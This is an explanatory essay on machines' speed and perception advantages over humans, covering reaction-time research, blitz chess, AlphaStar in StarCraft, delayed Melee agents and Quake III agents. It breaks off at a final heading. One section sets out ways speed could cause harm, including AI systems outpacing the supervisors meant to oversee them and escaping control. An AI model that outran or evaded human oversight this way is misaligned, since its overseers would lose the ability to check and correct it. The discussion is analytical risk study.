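# Speed and perception advantages of machines over humans as a source of risk

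## What advantages do machines have besides better strategy?

A machine can outperform a person at a task without choosing better actions, by reacting sooner, observing more of the situation, or carrying out each action with fewer errors. These advantages appear in video games, driving, financial trading, computer security and weapons. They matter for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because a system could overwhelm people, or escape their control, even if it plans no better than they do.

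The plainest example is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors, built by Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes how it works. A camera films the human player's hand, and a computer classifies its shape every 2 milliseconds (ms). The program finds a fingertip in a black-and-white version of the image, scans a line a few pixels to one side of the tip, and counts how often the line crosses between black and white. The count distinguishes rock, paper and scissors, and the robot hand forms whichever shape wins. In the recorded trial, the person took about 60 ms to finish the gesture. The robot started moving about 30 ms after the person did and finished within another 30 ms, so both hands stopped at almost the same moment and the player could not see the delay. Tech Briefs'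 *Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot Has 100% Winning Rate* describes a later version that also follows the player's hand as it moves.

The rock-paper-scissors robot hand has no strategy. When both players choose at once, no strategy wins more than a third of the rounds on average against a player who picks at random. The robot chooses after seeing its opponent's shape, so it needs only the rules to win. Katsuki and colleagues report timings from a high-speed camera but no tally of games. The 100% winning rate follows from the design, as long as the camera recognises the shape in time.

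A machine can have four kinds of advantage over a human. A *speed advantage* means reacting sooner, or acting more often per second, than a human can. A *perception advantage* means observing more of the situation, or observing it sooner or more exactly, than a human can. An *execution advantage* means carrying out the chosen action without slips, fatigue or lapses of attention. A *strategic advantage* means choosing better actions given the same information and time. The robot hand wins because its fast camera gives it a perception advantage and its fast motors give it a speed advantage.

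### Why the advantages are hard to separate

Most contests are less clear than this one, partly because a machine can use spare time to make better decisions. Suppose a program needs 20 ms for a choice that takes a person 500 ms. It can act at once, or it can spend the other 480 ms comparing more options and make a better move at the same moment as the person. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, make a similar point about chess. Even grandmasters examine candidate moves one at a time, and a player who could follow many lines in parallel on the same clock would gain a powerful advantage. That advantage is strategic by the definition above, since both players have equal time, but it comes from faster computation.

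People who correctly predict what will happen can also sometimes keep up with machines that react much faster. Expert typists reach ten keystrokes a second because English is so predictable, and Zheng and Meister note that their speed drops steeply when they have to type random letters. Practice also helps. Reaction time normally grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses (Hick's law), but *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many options they had. Renaud, in *Study reveals brain's predictive power*, reports work by Andrew Pruszynski and collaborators showing that motor circuits anticipate disturbances, which helps people react faster and more accurately.

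Better perception can also look like faster reactions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews a dispute over OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2. The program had a reaction time of 200 ms, in theory comparable to a human's, yet it interrupted opponents' spells in ways that looked impossible for people. It also had full-state access, which means it received exact data from the game software instead of reading a screen. A human player has to click on each unit to learn its health and attack strength. The program always had those figures for every unit in view, so it didn't have to spend any of its 200 ms finding them.

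Experimenters can study these advantages separately by removing one at a time. They can add an action delay between a program's decision and its effect, or limit what the program observes, as DeepMind did when it made AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, move a camera around the map. If the win rate falls after such a change, that is evidence that the program's wins depended partly on the advantage removed, even though Canaan and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that no completely fair comparison between people and machines exists.

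### Human limits

The simplest reaction a laboratory can measure is pressing a button when anything appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand and found a mean reaction time of 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the delays of the monitor and mouse. They estimated that detecting the stimulus took about 131 ms of this. Reaction time differed little with age, by roughly half a millisecond per year.

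Having to choose between responses more than doubles human reaction time. In a companion experiment, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. The mean reaction time was 550 ms overall and 472 ms among people aged 18 to 24. Subtracting simple reaction times left about 319 ms for telling the letters apart and selecting a response. Each person's times also varied from trial to trial, with an average standard deviation of 162 ms. Participants got 93.5% of the letters right, but the test sped up as they succeeded, so its design accounts for some of the errors. Slower participants tended to be more accurate. A fast machine can also trade time for quality, and can gain much more from the same amount of extra time.

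Human attention is slow, and it can also follow only a limited number of objects at once. In *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (2026), Adamian, Akalan and Andersen had 17 people follow four of eight identical discs around a screen for four seconds. Accuracy fell from 97% to 82% when the discs moved nearly three times as fast. In earlier experiments that they cite, people could follow at most eight or nine slow objects, and perhaps only one fast one.

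People concentrating on one task also miss other things in plain view, an effect known as inattentional blindness. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts failed to notice a fully visible stimulus, a difference small enough to be chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes a study in which Drew and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to a stack of CT scans and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules. Only 4 of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla. A computer can process every part of every scan at the same resolution, but software that detects only nodules would not report the gorilla either.

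Zheng and Meister estimate the human information rate at only about 10 bits per second. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) For a given task, they start with the uncertainty about what a person will do in the next second, H(A), and subtract the part that makes no difference to the task, H(A|C), such as how hard a typist strikes a key. The remainder, I = H(A) − H(A|C), is the person's information rate. An advanced typist produces two words a second at five characters a word, and English carries about 1 bit per character because most letters are easy to guess, which gives 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. They also consider a champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded after inspecting it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so the champion took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per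 second.

The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for choice reactions to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second for pointing with a mouse. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second.

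The estimate also covers choices and leaves out most bodily control. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, while the fingers, touch and eyes make many fine corrections that the measure does not count separately. Similarly, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei praised the finding on conscious tasks but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The limit therefore matters most for work made up of many separate decisions. It also applies to a single train of thought, and people seem to have only one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that why they cannot is a deep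 mystery. Software is not restricted in this way, because its operator can run as many copies as the hardware allows.

Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power keeps doubling. This inference seems hasty, because more computation does not by itself shorten the time a sensor or motor takes to respond.

### Latency and throughput

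*Reaction latency* is the time from an event to the start of the response. *End-to-end latency* is the total delay until the response is complete, and it has four parts:

end-to-end latency = sensing + deciding + transmitting + moving

In the letter test, telling the letters apart and selecting a response took more than half of the human total, 319 of 550 ms. The robot hand's computer, by contrast, delivers a new reading every 2 ms, so most of the first 30 ms presumably passes while the player's fingers take a recognisable shape. The next 30 ms goes on moving the robot's own fingers. A faster processor would therefore hardly shorten the robot's response. Transmission takes almost no time when the camera and motors are on the same bench, but it can account for most of the delay when a machine depends on a distant computer or operator.

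A delay matters more when the surroundings change faster. Suppose a person has an end-to-end latency of 250 ms and a machine has one of 20 ms. An object closing at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 7.5 metres during the person's delay and 0.6 metres during the machine's. If the object first appears 100 metres away, it arrives after 3.3 seconds and both can respond. If it appears 5 metres away, it arrives after 167 ms and only the machine can respond. If it appears half a metre away, neither can. The speed advantage therefore decides the outcome only when the time available is longer than the machine's delay and shorter than the person's. When several seconds are available, choosing the right response matters much more than starting it 230 ms earlier.

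*Throughput* is the amount of work done per unit of time, and it can be high even when each response is slow. A service that takes two seconds per image but handles 1,000 images at once has a throughput of 500 images per second and a latency of two seconds. It could sort a large photo archive quickly but would be too slow to catch a falling cup. Large language models often combine high throughput with a noticeable wait for each answer. Human vision is similar in a way. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to about 100 million bits per second, yet the people Woods and colleagues tested needed about 131 ms to detect a bull's-eye on a bright screen.

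Reaction speed and the rate of action are easy to confuse in video games, where a common measure of skill is *actions per minute* (APM), the number of commands a player gives in a minute. Professional StarCraft players reach 1,000 APM in intense battles, according to Zheng and Meister. That is one command every 60 ms, far less than a simple reaction time, so most of these commands cannot be reactions to separate events. The players must be running through practised sequences, and many of the key presses repeat an order already given. A high APM therefore doesn't show that a player can respond quickly to a surprise.

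### Three routes from speed to harm

A machine's speed is not necessarily harmful. Katsuki and colleagues proposed their system for factories, where a robot that keeps pace with a worker's hands could be useful. But speed could lead to harm in three distinct ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The rock-paper-scissors player knows which move would win but can't make it in time because the opponent is too fast. A driver, a network administrator or an air-defence crew could be in the same position if events move too quickly for a person to respond but not for a machine. A machine can cause harm this way only if it reacts faster than the victim and the victim has no other protection, such as distance, a barrier or a fast machine of their own.

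That last protection creates another risk because machines may react to one another. Two systems that each respond to the other within 20 ms can exchange about 27 responses in the 550 ms that an average adult needs to tell one letter from another. If each response is slightly stronger than the one before, a small error can grow large before anyone understands what is happening. This can happen even if neither system is hostile or especially capable.

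The remaining risk is that supervisors cannot keep up with a machine in their charge. Throughput matters here as much as latency, because a thousand slow programs can make more decisions than one person can read. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* makes a related case for slowness in digital archives, arguing that a system built to operate fast tends to fail fast, especially under attack, whereas slow failure gives warning and leaves time for recovery. LOCKSS, an archiving system that follows this principle, has rate-limiters that, among other things, prevent an attacker from changing many copies in a short period. An archive can run slowly because nobody needs its output urgently, but a braking system or a missile interceptor would fail at its job if it ran slowly enough for a supervisor to keep up.

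## Did machines win at chess and StarCraft by speed or by better decisions?

Chess is easier to analyse than StarCraft because players take turns and hand speed rarely matters. Each player has about five minutes for a whole game of blitz chess, and hours for a slow tournament game. If a program does better at blitz than at slow chess against the same people, this is probably because having less time to think weakens its play less than theirs.

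### Blitz and slow chess

In the 1990s programs did much better at blitz. Frederic Friedel, co-founder of ChessBase, recalls in *Thirty years happy birthday Fritz 2* (2021) that world champion Garry Kasparov played about 35 blitz games against the company's program Fritz in 1992. Kasparov lost four, his first losses to a computer. In May 1994 Fritz entered a blitz tournament in Munich against 17 grandmasters, beat nine of them, including Kasparov, and tied with him for first place. Kasparov then won a play-off 4–1 (Hartston, *Chess*, 1994).

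Fritz's results in Munich corresponded to a rating above 2800 on chess's Elo scale. At a slow grandmaster tournament in Bad Godesberg, it scored 5.5 out of 11, a performance of 2452 according to ChessBase. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, so a player with the Munich rating would expect to score about 88% against one with the Bad Godesberg rating. Time pressure may not explain the whole gap, since some opponents in Bad Godesberg had practised at home against their own copies of the program.

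A match in July 1998 gives a cleaner comparison, because the program Rebel 10 and Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, played each other at three speeds within a few days. Rebel won the five-minute games 3–1 and the 15-minute games 1.5–0.5, according to Rediff's *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand* (1998). Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998) reported that Anand then won the slow games 1.5–0.5, and that the program was short of time by the end of the last one. With only two slow games, this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the results from Fritz.

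This is probably because people's play gets worse faster than a program's as time runs out. In Munich the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, a future world champion, lost a piece for nothing within 11 moves, according to The Independent's *Chess*. A program rarely makes that kind of mistake at any speed, because it can check every short sequence of captures in a fraction of a second. Ten times as much time lets it look only a little further ahead, because the number of positions multiplies with each further move. A grandmaster with more time can avoid blunders and think about long-term plans, which the programs of the 1990s judged badly. Rediff noted that Rebel tended to ignore a gradual build-up of its opponent's pawns.

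Machines later won at slow chess too. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue won a slow game against Kasparov in 1996 and a six-game match in 1997, and by 2006 a program on an ordinary computer could beat the world champion in a slow match. Computers had already beaten some strong players in slow games by the late 1980s, but they seem to have beaten the very best players at blitz several years before they did so at slow chess. Anyone who dismissed the blitz wins as a result of the time limit would have underestimated how soon machines would win slow games.

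### Fast StarCraft programs that lost

StarCraft and its sequel StarCraft II are real-time strategy games. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army, and both players act at the same time instead of taking turns. Players can see the enemy only near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout. They call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units, especially in battle, *micro*. Good micro includes pulling back a damaged unit before it dies, or concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemy.

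Deciding faster lets a StarCraft player make more moves, whereas a chess player still gets only one per turn. The extra moves help with micro, the detailed control of units in battle. Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that a player with the smaller army can often win a battle by controlling it better, and adds that simple programs called bots had for years been able to steer dozens of units separately in ways that no person could.

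In 2017 Sejong University in Seoul matched four bots against Song Byung-gu, one of the world's best players of the original StarCraft. Song won all four games in 27 minutes total, according to BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*, even though one bot, from Norway, reached 19,000 actions per minute, or one every 3 ms. Top players reach about 600 per minute. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" but thought they lost because they were too cautious.

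Before AlphaStar, no StarCraft bot had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019). The most successful bots issued tens of thousands of actions per minute or received information on the whole map at once. In 2018 Dave Churchill, who organised a yearly contest between bots, told MIT Technology Review that they were nowhere near as good as experts (*An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*). Inhuman speed was clearly not enough to win, but it could still have been decisive for a program that also made reasonable decisions. AlphaStar was the first program on which anyone could test this.

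### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, a neural network, to imitate recorded human games. DeepMind then ran a league in which many versions of the network played one another, and each version learned from its wins and losses. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a single version experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days.

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar won 5–0 against Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO. Players choose one of three factions, and this version of AlphaStar could play only the Protoss. TLO normally plays the Zerg, so he was at some disadvantage. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar also won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who specialises in the Protoss. MaNa had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit (Korzekwa, 2020).

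Like OpenAI's Dota 2 program, AlphaStar had full-state access in these games. It received a list of units with their exact attributes and sent back commands naming the unit and the target, so it could not click on the wrong spot or press the wrong key. It also received information from the whole map at once, except for areas its own units couldn't observe. A human player has to move a camera and can look at only one part of the map in detail at a time. AlphaStar therefore had advantages in perception and execution, regardless of how many actions it took.

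DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions, in both macro and micro, and not because of speed or this interface. It reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 ms to act on what it observed. People in Woods and colleagues' tests needed less time than that for a simple reaction, but more to choose between two buttons. Five days after publishing these figures, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's number, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

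### What the replays show about speed

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, examined the replay files, which record every command. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa also had the higher peak over five seconds, 615 APM against AlphaStar's 495. So far, these figures support DeepMind's account.

But the two players were doing very different things at their peaks. MaNa peaked early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving new orders to either. AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably decided the game, while moving units separately, choosing targets and using special abilities. Korzekwa also looked at a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, made about 100 actions. Roughly a third came from repeating the same command,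 which a player can do by holding down a key.

Average APM is misleading because it counts useless commands and doesn't show when the useful ones happen. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his own play against the game's built-in opponent, his average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before. A ten-minute game at 180 APM contains 1,800 commands, and ten five-second bursts at 500 APM would use only about 420 of them. A player could therefore fight every important battle at that rate and still have a lower average than MaNa.

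To find out how fast people act in battle, Korzekwa measured players' APM in 15 replays of professional matches, using five-second periods in and out of combat. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. A few combat peaks were higher, but these seemed to include repeated clicks or orders to train new units, and Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat alone. One player won a match without a recorded combat peak above 215 APM.

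AlphaStar was well above this range. In its five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found 14 cases where it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat, and six where it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds. In every game it won, its APM peaked at just under 500 or higher. At 500 APM a player gives about 42 commands in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 at the usual human peaks, and AlphaStar wasted none of them on repeated clicks. Korzekwa concluded that this speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it.

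The method has several weaknesses, most of which Korzekwa lists himself:

- He found fast players by asking Reddit users, and analysed only 15 of the 51 replays collected.
- He decided by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert on the game.
- The software seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which could matter a lot when each period lasts only five.
- It also left some actions out of the count, and the choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary.

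These problems make the exact numbers doubtful, but they probably don't overturn the conclusion. Choosing players with a reputation for speed should, if anything, have made the human peaks too high. A more serious gap is that Korzekwa measured how fast AlphaStar fought, but not whether it would still have won if it had fought more slowly. In some games it may have been far enough ahead to win anyway.

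### The loss with a camera

DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera. It still received a list of units instead of an image, but it got details only for the part of the map in view and had to spend actions moving the camera. MaNa played one live game against this version on 24 January 2019 and won.

The camera version had a different view of the map from the versions that beat MaNa in December, but it had also trained for only seven days, half as long as they had. Those versions won 94% of their training games against the versions that had played TLO, which had trained for about as long as the camera version. The shorter training alone could have made AlphaStar much weaker, so the result is not a direct test of the perception advantage, though many people took it as one.

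In the live game, MaNa also found a flaw in AlphaStar. When he kept harassing its base, the program repeatedly failed to manage its units sensibly. The December versions may have had the same flaw, since they may never have faced this tactic in training and MaNa may not have tried it on them. If they did, the camera explains less of AlphaStar's loss.

Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training were the main causes. The camera version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army, as one would expect of a program that could no longer follow everything at once. However, DeepMind reported that the camera version was almost as strong as a new version without a camera when both played against the league of other AlphaStar programs, though those programs might not exploit the same weaknesses as a person would.

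A single game can't settle this, because a program that beat MaNa 80% of the time would still lose one game in five. A later experiment by Vinyals and colleagues gives better evidence of the camera's effect. It tested versions trained only to imitate people, with and without the camera, against the strongest of the game's standard built-in opponents. The camera reduced the win rate from 96% to 87%. This is a real disadvantage, though the built-in opponent is far weaker than MaNa and presumably worse at exploiting divided attention.

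### AlphaStar under tighter limits

In July 2019 DeepMind began testing AlphaStar on Battle.net, the online service that matches StarCraft II players of similar skill. The final version, which Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature*, could play all three races and always viewed the map through a camera. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 ms to process an observation and act. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average after 370 ms, so it could react late to surprises.

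AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part. It won 61 of its last 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

| Date | Opponent | View of the map | Training | Result for AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO, not playing his usual race | Whole map | About 1 week | Won 5–0 |
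| 19 December 2018 | MaNa | Whole map | About 2 weeks | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | Camera | 1 week | Lost 1 game |
| Summer 2019 | Online players | Camera, with tighter action limit | 44 days | Won 61 of 90 |

The action limit is less strict than it sounds. Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute. But DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) explains that one of these actions can combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game may count as three. The limit could therefore allow up to 792 actions per minute by the game's count. The final version averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, depending on the race, with a maximum of 823. Its human opponents had similar averages and much higher maximums, up to 4,166.

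Vinyals and colleagues take these figures as evidence that AlphaStar's peaks were slower than people's, but the comparison has the same problem as January's. A rate of 4,166 actions a minute means one every 14 ms, which almost certainly comes from holding down a key, and the figures don't separate combat from the rest of the game. Korzekwa's observations are more reassuring. In replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar online, the highest peaks he found were about 380 actions a minute, and they occurred outside combat.

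AlphaStar still had some other advantages. It received exact figures that people have to remember or work out, such as when an enemy unit could next fire, and it could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. But it chose targets on a coarse grid, which made it less precise than a person within the camera's view. TLO, who advised DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, thought AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. However, some people who watched replays of the online games noticed actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

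AlphaStar also made some very poor decisions. Korzekwa describes it trapping its own units inside its base with new buildings, crowding its army into a dangerous bottleneck and sticking with a strategy that was clearly failing. Its opponents mostly didn't know who they were playing, so they had little chance to practise against these habits. Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered before and not yet close to the level of a world champion. Its best rating, 6,275 with the Protoss, was slightly below TLO's rating of about 6,335.

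### Speed or decisions?

Speed may have decided the matches of December 2018. In combat, AlphaStar acted at rates that Korzekwa could not confirm any professional had reached, without misclicks and with the whole map in view. It beat MaNa 5–0, but after DeepMind imposed tighter limits, Korzekwa would not have expected it to win a rematch against TLO. The comparison is rough because AlphaStar's training and the races it had to play also changed, but a decline is what one would expect if speed had decided the earlier matches.

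On the opposite reading, AlphaStar won by making better decisions. A bot with 19,000 APM lost to Song in 2017, so speed alone was not enough. AlphaStar won with a small fraction of that rate, so it must have been doing something the earlier bots were not. The Grandmaster result supports this, since a program with roughly human speed and a camera could not have beaten so many strong players without a reasonable grasp of macro and of when to fight.

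An experiment by Vinyals and colleagues supports the view that better decisions mattered more than speed. They trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other AlphaStar programs. The version with the normal limit scored 1,540. Halving the limit made almost no difference (1,536), while cutting it to a quarter reduced the rating to 1,419 and cutting it to a tenth reduced it to 1,145. Surprisingly, doubling the limit (1,411) or removing it (1,392) also made the program weaker. The researchers suggest that the faster versions spent their training on perfecting micro, the fine control of units, and learned fewer strategies. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO similarly said that before the limits, the program often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack.

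However, these ratings come from games between programs on one map, after short training. A program that relies on perfect micro may do badly against other programs with good micro and still overwhelm people, who can't match it. The experiment shows that AlphaStar could play well without extra speed, but not that the December versions did so.

Both readings are probably right about part of the record. AlphaStar made decisions good enough to enter the decisive battles on roughly equal terms, which earlier bots could not do against professionals. Its speed and precision then helped it win those battles. The extra speed in combat was probably necessary for beating MaNa, but probably not for reaching Grandmaster.

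The question is also in a sense badly posed, because speed and decision-making overlap. Professional StarCraft players reach 600 APM outside combat but only about half that in combat, so their fingers are not the main limit. They need time to choose and aim each command, so part of AlphaStar's speed advantage in battle came from making acceptable decisions faster, as Fritz did at blitz. In slow chess, people could show that they still judged positions better than the program did. Nobody has run the equivalent StarCraft match, at a tenth of normal speed, which would have given MaNa time to think about every unit.

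## How well do machines play when slowed to human speed?

Slowing the machine is easier than slowing the game, and researchers have done this in several games faster than StarCraft. They either delay the program's actions or make some of its commands fail, then measure how much worse it plays.

The drop can exaggerate how much a program needed its speed, though. A program slowed only after training has no chance to adapt. One that trains with the delay from the beginning can adapt, but the delay also makes learning harder.

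### Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. It shows 60 frames a second, so each frame lasts about 17 ms, and good players are often at the limit of their reaction time. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a neural network for two weeks against old copies of itself and then took it to two tournaments. In the results they list, against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th, the network scored 65 knockouts and was knocked out 36 times.

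The program reacted in 2 frames (33 ms), while people need more than 200 ms. It also read both characters' positions, speeds and current moves from the game's memory. But it could use only 54 combinations of stick and buttons, fewer than skilled players use.

Firoiu and colleagues point out that their character, Captain Falcon, is badly suited to exploiting fast reactions because his attacks take about 250 ms to become active. This is true of attacking, but fast reactions probably still helped the program defend. Its opponents also played Captain Falcon, so it had more than 200 ms left to respond after noticing an attack, while a person had almost no time.

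They then trained versions with a delay, giving each one the most recent frames and the actions it had taken during them. Versions with a delay of 2 or 4 frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around 6 to 10 frames, or 100 to 167 ms. Even the slowest of these reacted faster than a person, so the program seems to have been good mainly because it was fast.

Firoiu and colleagues suspected another cause, that the delayed versions may have played badly because the delay made it harder for them to learn. A program of this kind learns by trying actions and repeating those that lead to rewards, such as a knockout. With a delay, the reward comes later and more actions fall in between, so it is harder to work out which one led to it.

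### Predicting where an action will land

The next experiment supports this suspicion. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) argue that a delayed program struggles because it has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't seen yet. Suppose the program has just chosen to jump, and the jump will take effect in 100 ms. Its character is still on the ground, but an attack chosen now will happen in mid-air, where the same buttons produce a different move.

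The problem has a simple formal version. Time passes in steps, and without a delay the program observes the state of the game, s_t, and chooses an action, a_t, that takes effect at once. With a delay of d steps, a_t takes effect in the later state s_{t+d}, and the previous d actions are still waiting in a queue. The program therefore needs an extended state that includes the queue:

x_t = (s_t, a_{t−d}, a_{t−d+1}, …, a_{t−1})

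In principle this restores an ordinary learning problem, because x_t contains everything the program can know about the state in which its action will take effect. But with |A| possible actions and a delay of d steps, the number of states grows by a factor of |A|^d. For 54 actions and a delay of six steps, that factor is 54⁶, or about 25 billion. A program could visit only a tiny fraction of these states in training.

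In practice, giving programs the extended state did not fully make up for the delay. Firoiu and colleagues trained programs on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 ms. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five of the games, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. Longer delays also slowed learning and lowered final scores in Melee.

Their solution was a second network, P, that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The program applies P to each waiting action in turn, starting from the state it observes now:

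ŝ_t = s_t

ŝ_{t+i+1} = P(ŝ_{t+i}, a_{t−d+i}), for i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

After d predictions, it has an estimate of s_{t+d}, the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state. In the jump example, it would predict that the character will be in the air and choose an attack that works there. P learns by comparing its predictions with what happened. It has no separate model of the opponent, so it can only learn what opponents usually do.

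People seem to cope with their own delays in a similar way. Firoiu and colleagues cite the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which a moving object appears ahead of where it is, as evidence that the brain shows us a prediction of the present. This may be how tennis players return serves despite their slow nerves and muscles.

They tested three versions against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world:

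| Added delay | Prediction | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | No | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Fourteen games at the shorter delay is a small sample. A program with a true win rate of three in eight would lose six games in a row about 6% of the time. But prediction also helped when programs with a 200 ms delay played one another. Those that predicted all the way to the moment of action won by a wide margin against those that predicted half the way or not at all.

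Much of the earlier delayed programs' weakness therefore came from how they handled the delay. Speed probably still mattered, since the fast program of 2017 did well against players ranked above Professor Pro, while the slowed programs lost to him. But the programs also differed in their training. Even with the delay, the later programs could issue commands much faster than people. They could send one every two frames, or 1,800 a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400, according to Firoiu and colleagues.

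Prediction also takes computing time. With a delay of 300 ms, the program had to predict nine steps ahead for every action. It could no longer keep up with the game, so it couldn't play against people.

Firoiu and colleagues mention a Melee program that uses hand-written rules and no learning. It plays almost perfectly against people in a limited setting that lets it fully use its unlimited reaction speed. In this game, fast reactions can make up for simple decision-making.

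### Quake III

The best evidence that a machine can win without faster reactions comes from Quake III, a shooting game seen through the character's eyes. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used its Capture the Flag version, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Tagged players return to their base. The map changes from game to game, so players can't memorise it.

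These programs saw the game as images, as a person does, and had no direct access to its full state. The images were only 84 by 84 pixels and arrived 15 times a second, so people had the advantage in vision. People made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the programs. Forty people with experience of such games played in a tournament, in randomly mixed teams. A team of two programs captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people.

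At close range, the programs attempted a tag an average of 258 ms after an opponent came into view, while people took 559 ms. These times include turning to face the opponent, so they are not pure reaction times. Still, the human figure is close to the 550 ms that Woods and colleagues measured when people had to tell letters apart and choose a button. Strong human players did not respond significantly faster than average ones, so something else must have made them better.

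The programs were also more accurate than people, hitting with 80% of their tags compared with 48%. To find out how much this mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made a finished program less accurate by discarding some of its tags at random. Its win rate against a team of the game's scripted bots fell from about 100% to 90% as its accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. At human accuracy, it still won more often than people did, though by about the same average number of flags.

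Discarding tags also made the program slower, since it had to try again. Its win rate did not change until its average time to a successful tag passed 375 ms, and at 448 ms it won 85% of games. The test is limited because the program never became as slow as people, who took 627 ms on average to tag an opponent successfully, and because the scripted bots were weak opponents.

In *Capture the Flag*, a follow-up that answered both objections, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new programs that observed everything 267 ms late and tested them against people. Strong human players won 21% of their games, intermediate players 12%, and testers looking for weaknesses 30%. The delayed programs tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. If the delay simply added to the original programs' 258 ms, the new ones would have needed about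 525 ms to attempt a tag, almost as long as a person.

At roughly human speed, these programs still beat experienced players, apparently by being in the right place more often. But none of the 40 players was a top professional, and people who had time to study the original programs did better. Two professional game testers worked out which routes the programs preferred on one complicated map, drew plans and coordinated by talking to each other. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently on that map, even though the programs were faster and more accurate. When the maps changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

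### Blade & Soul, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo

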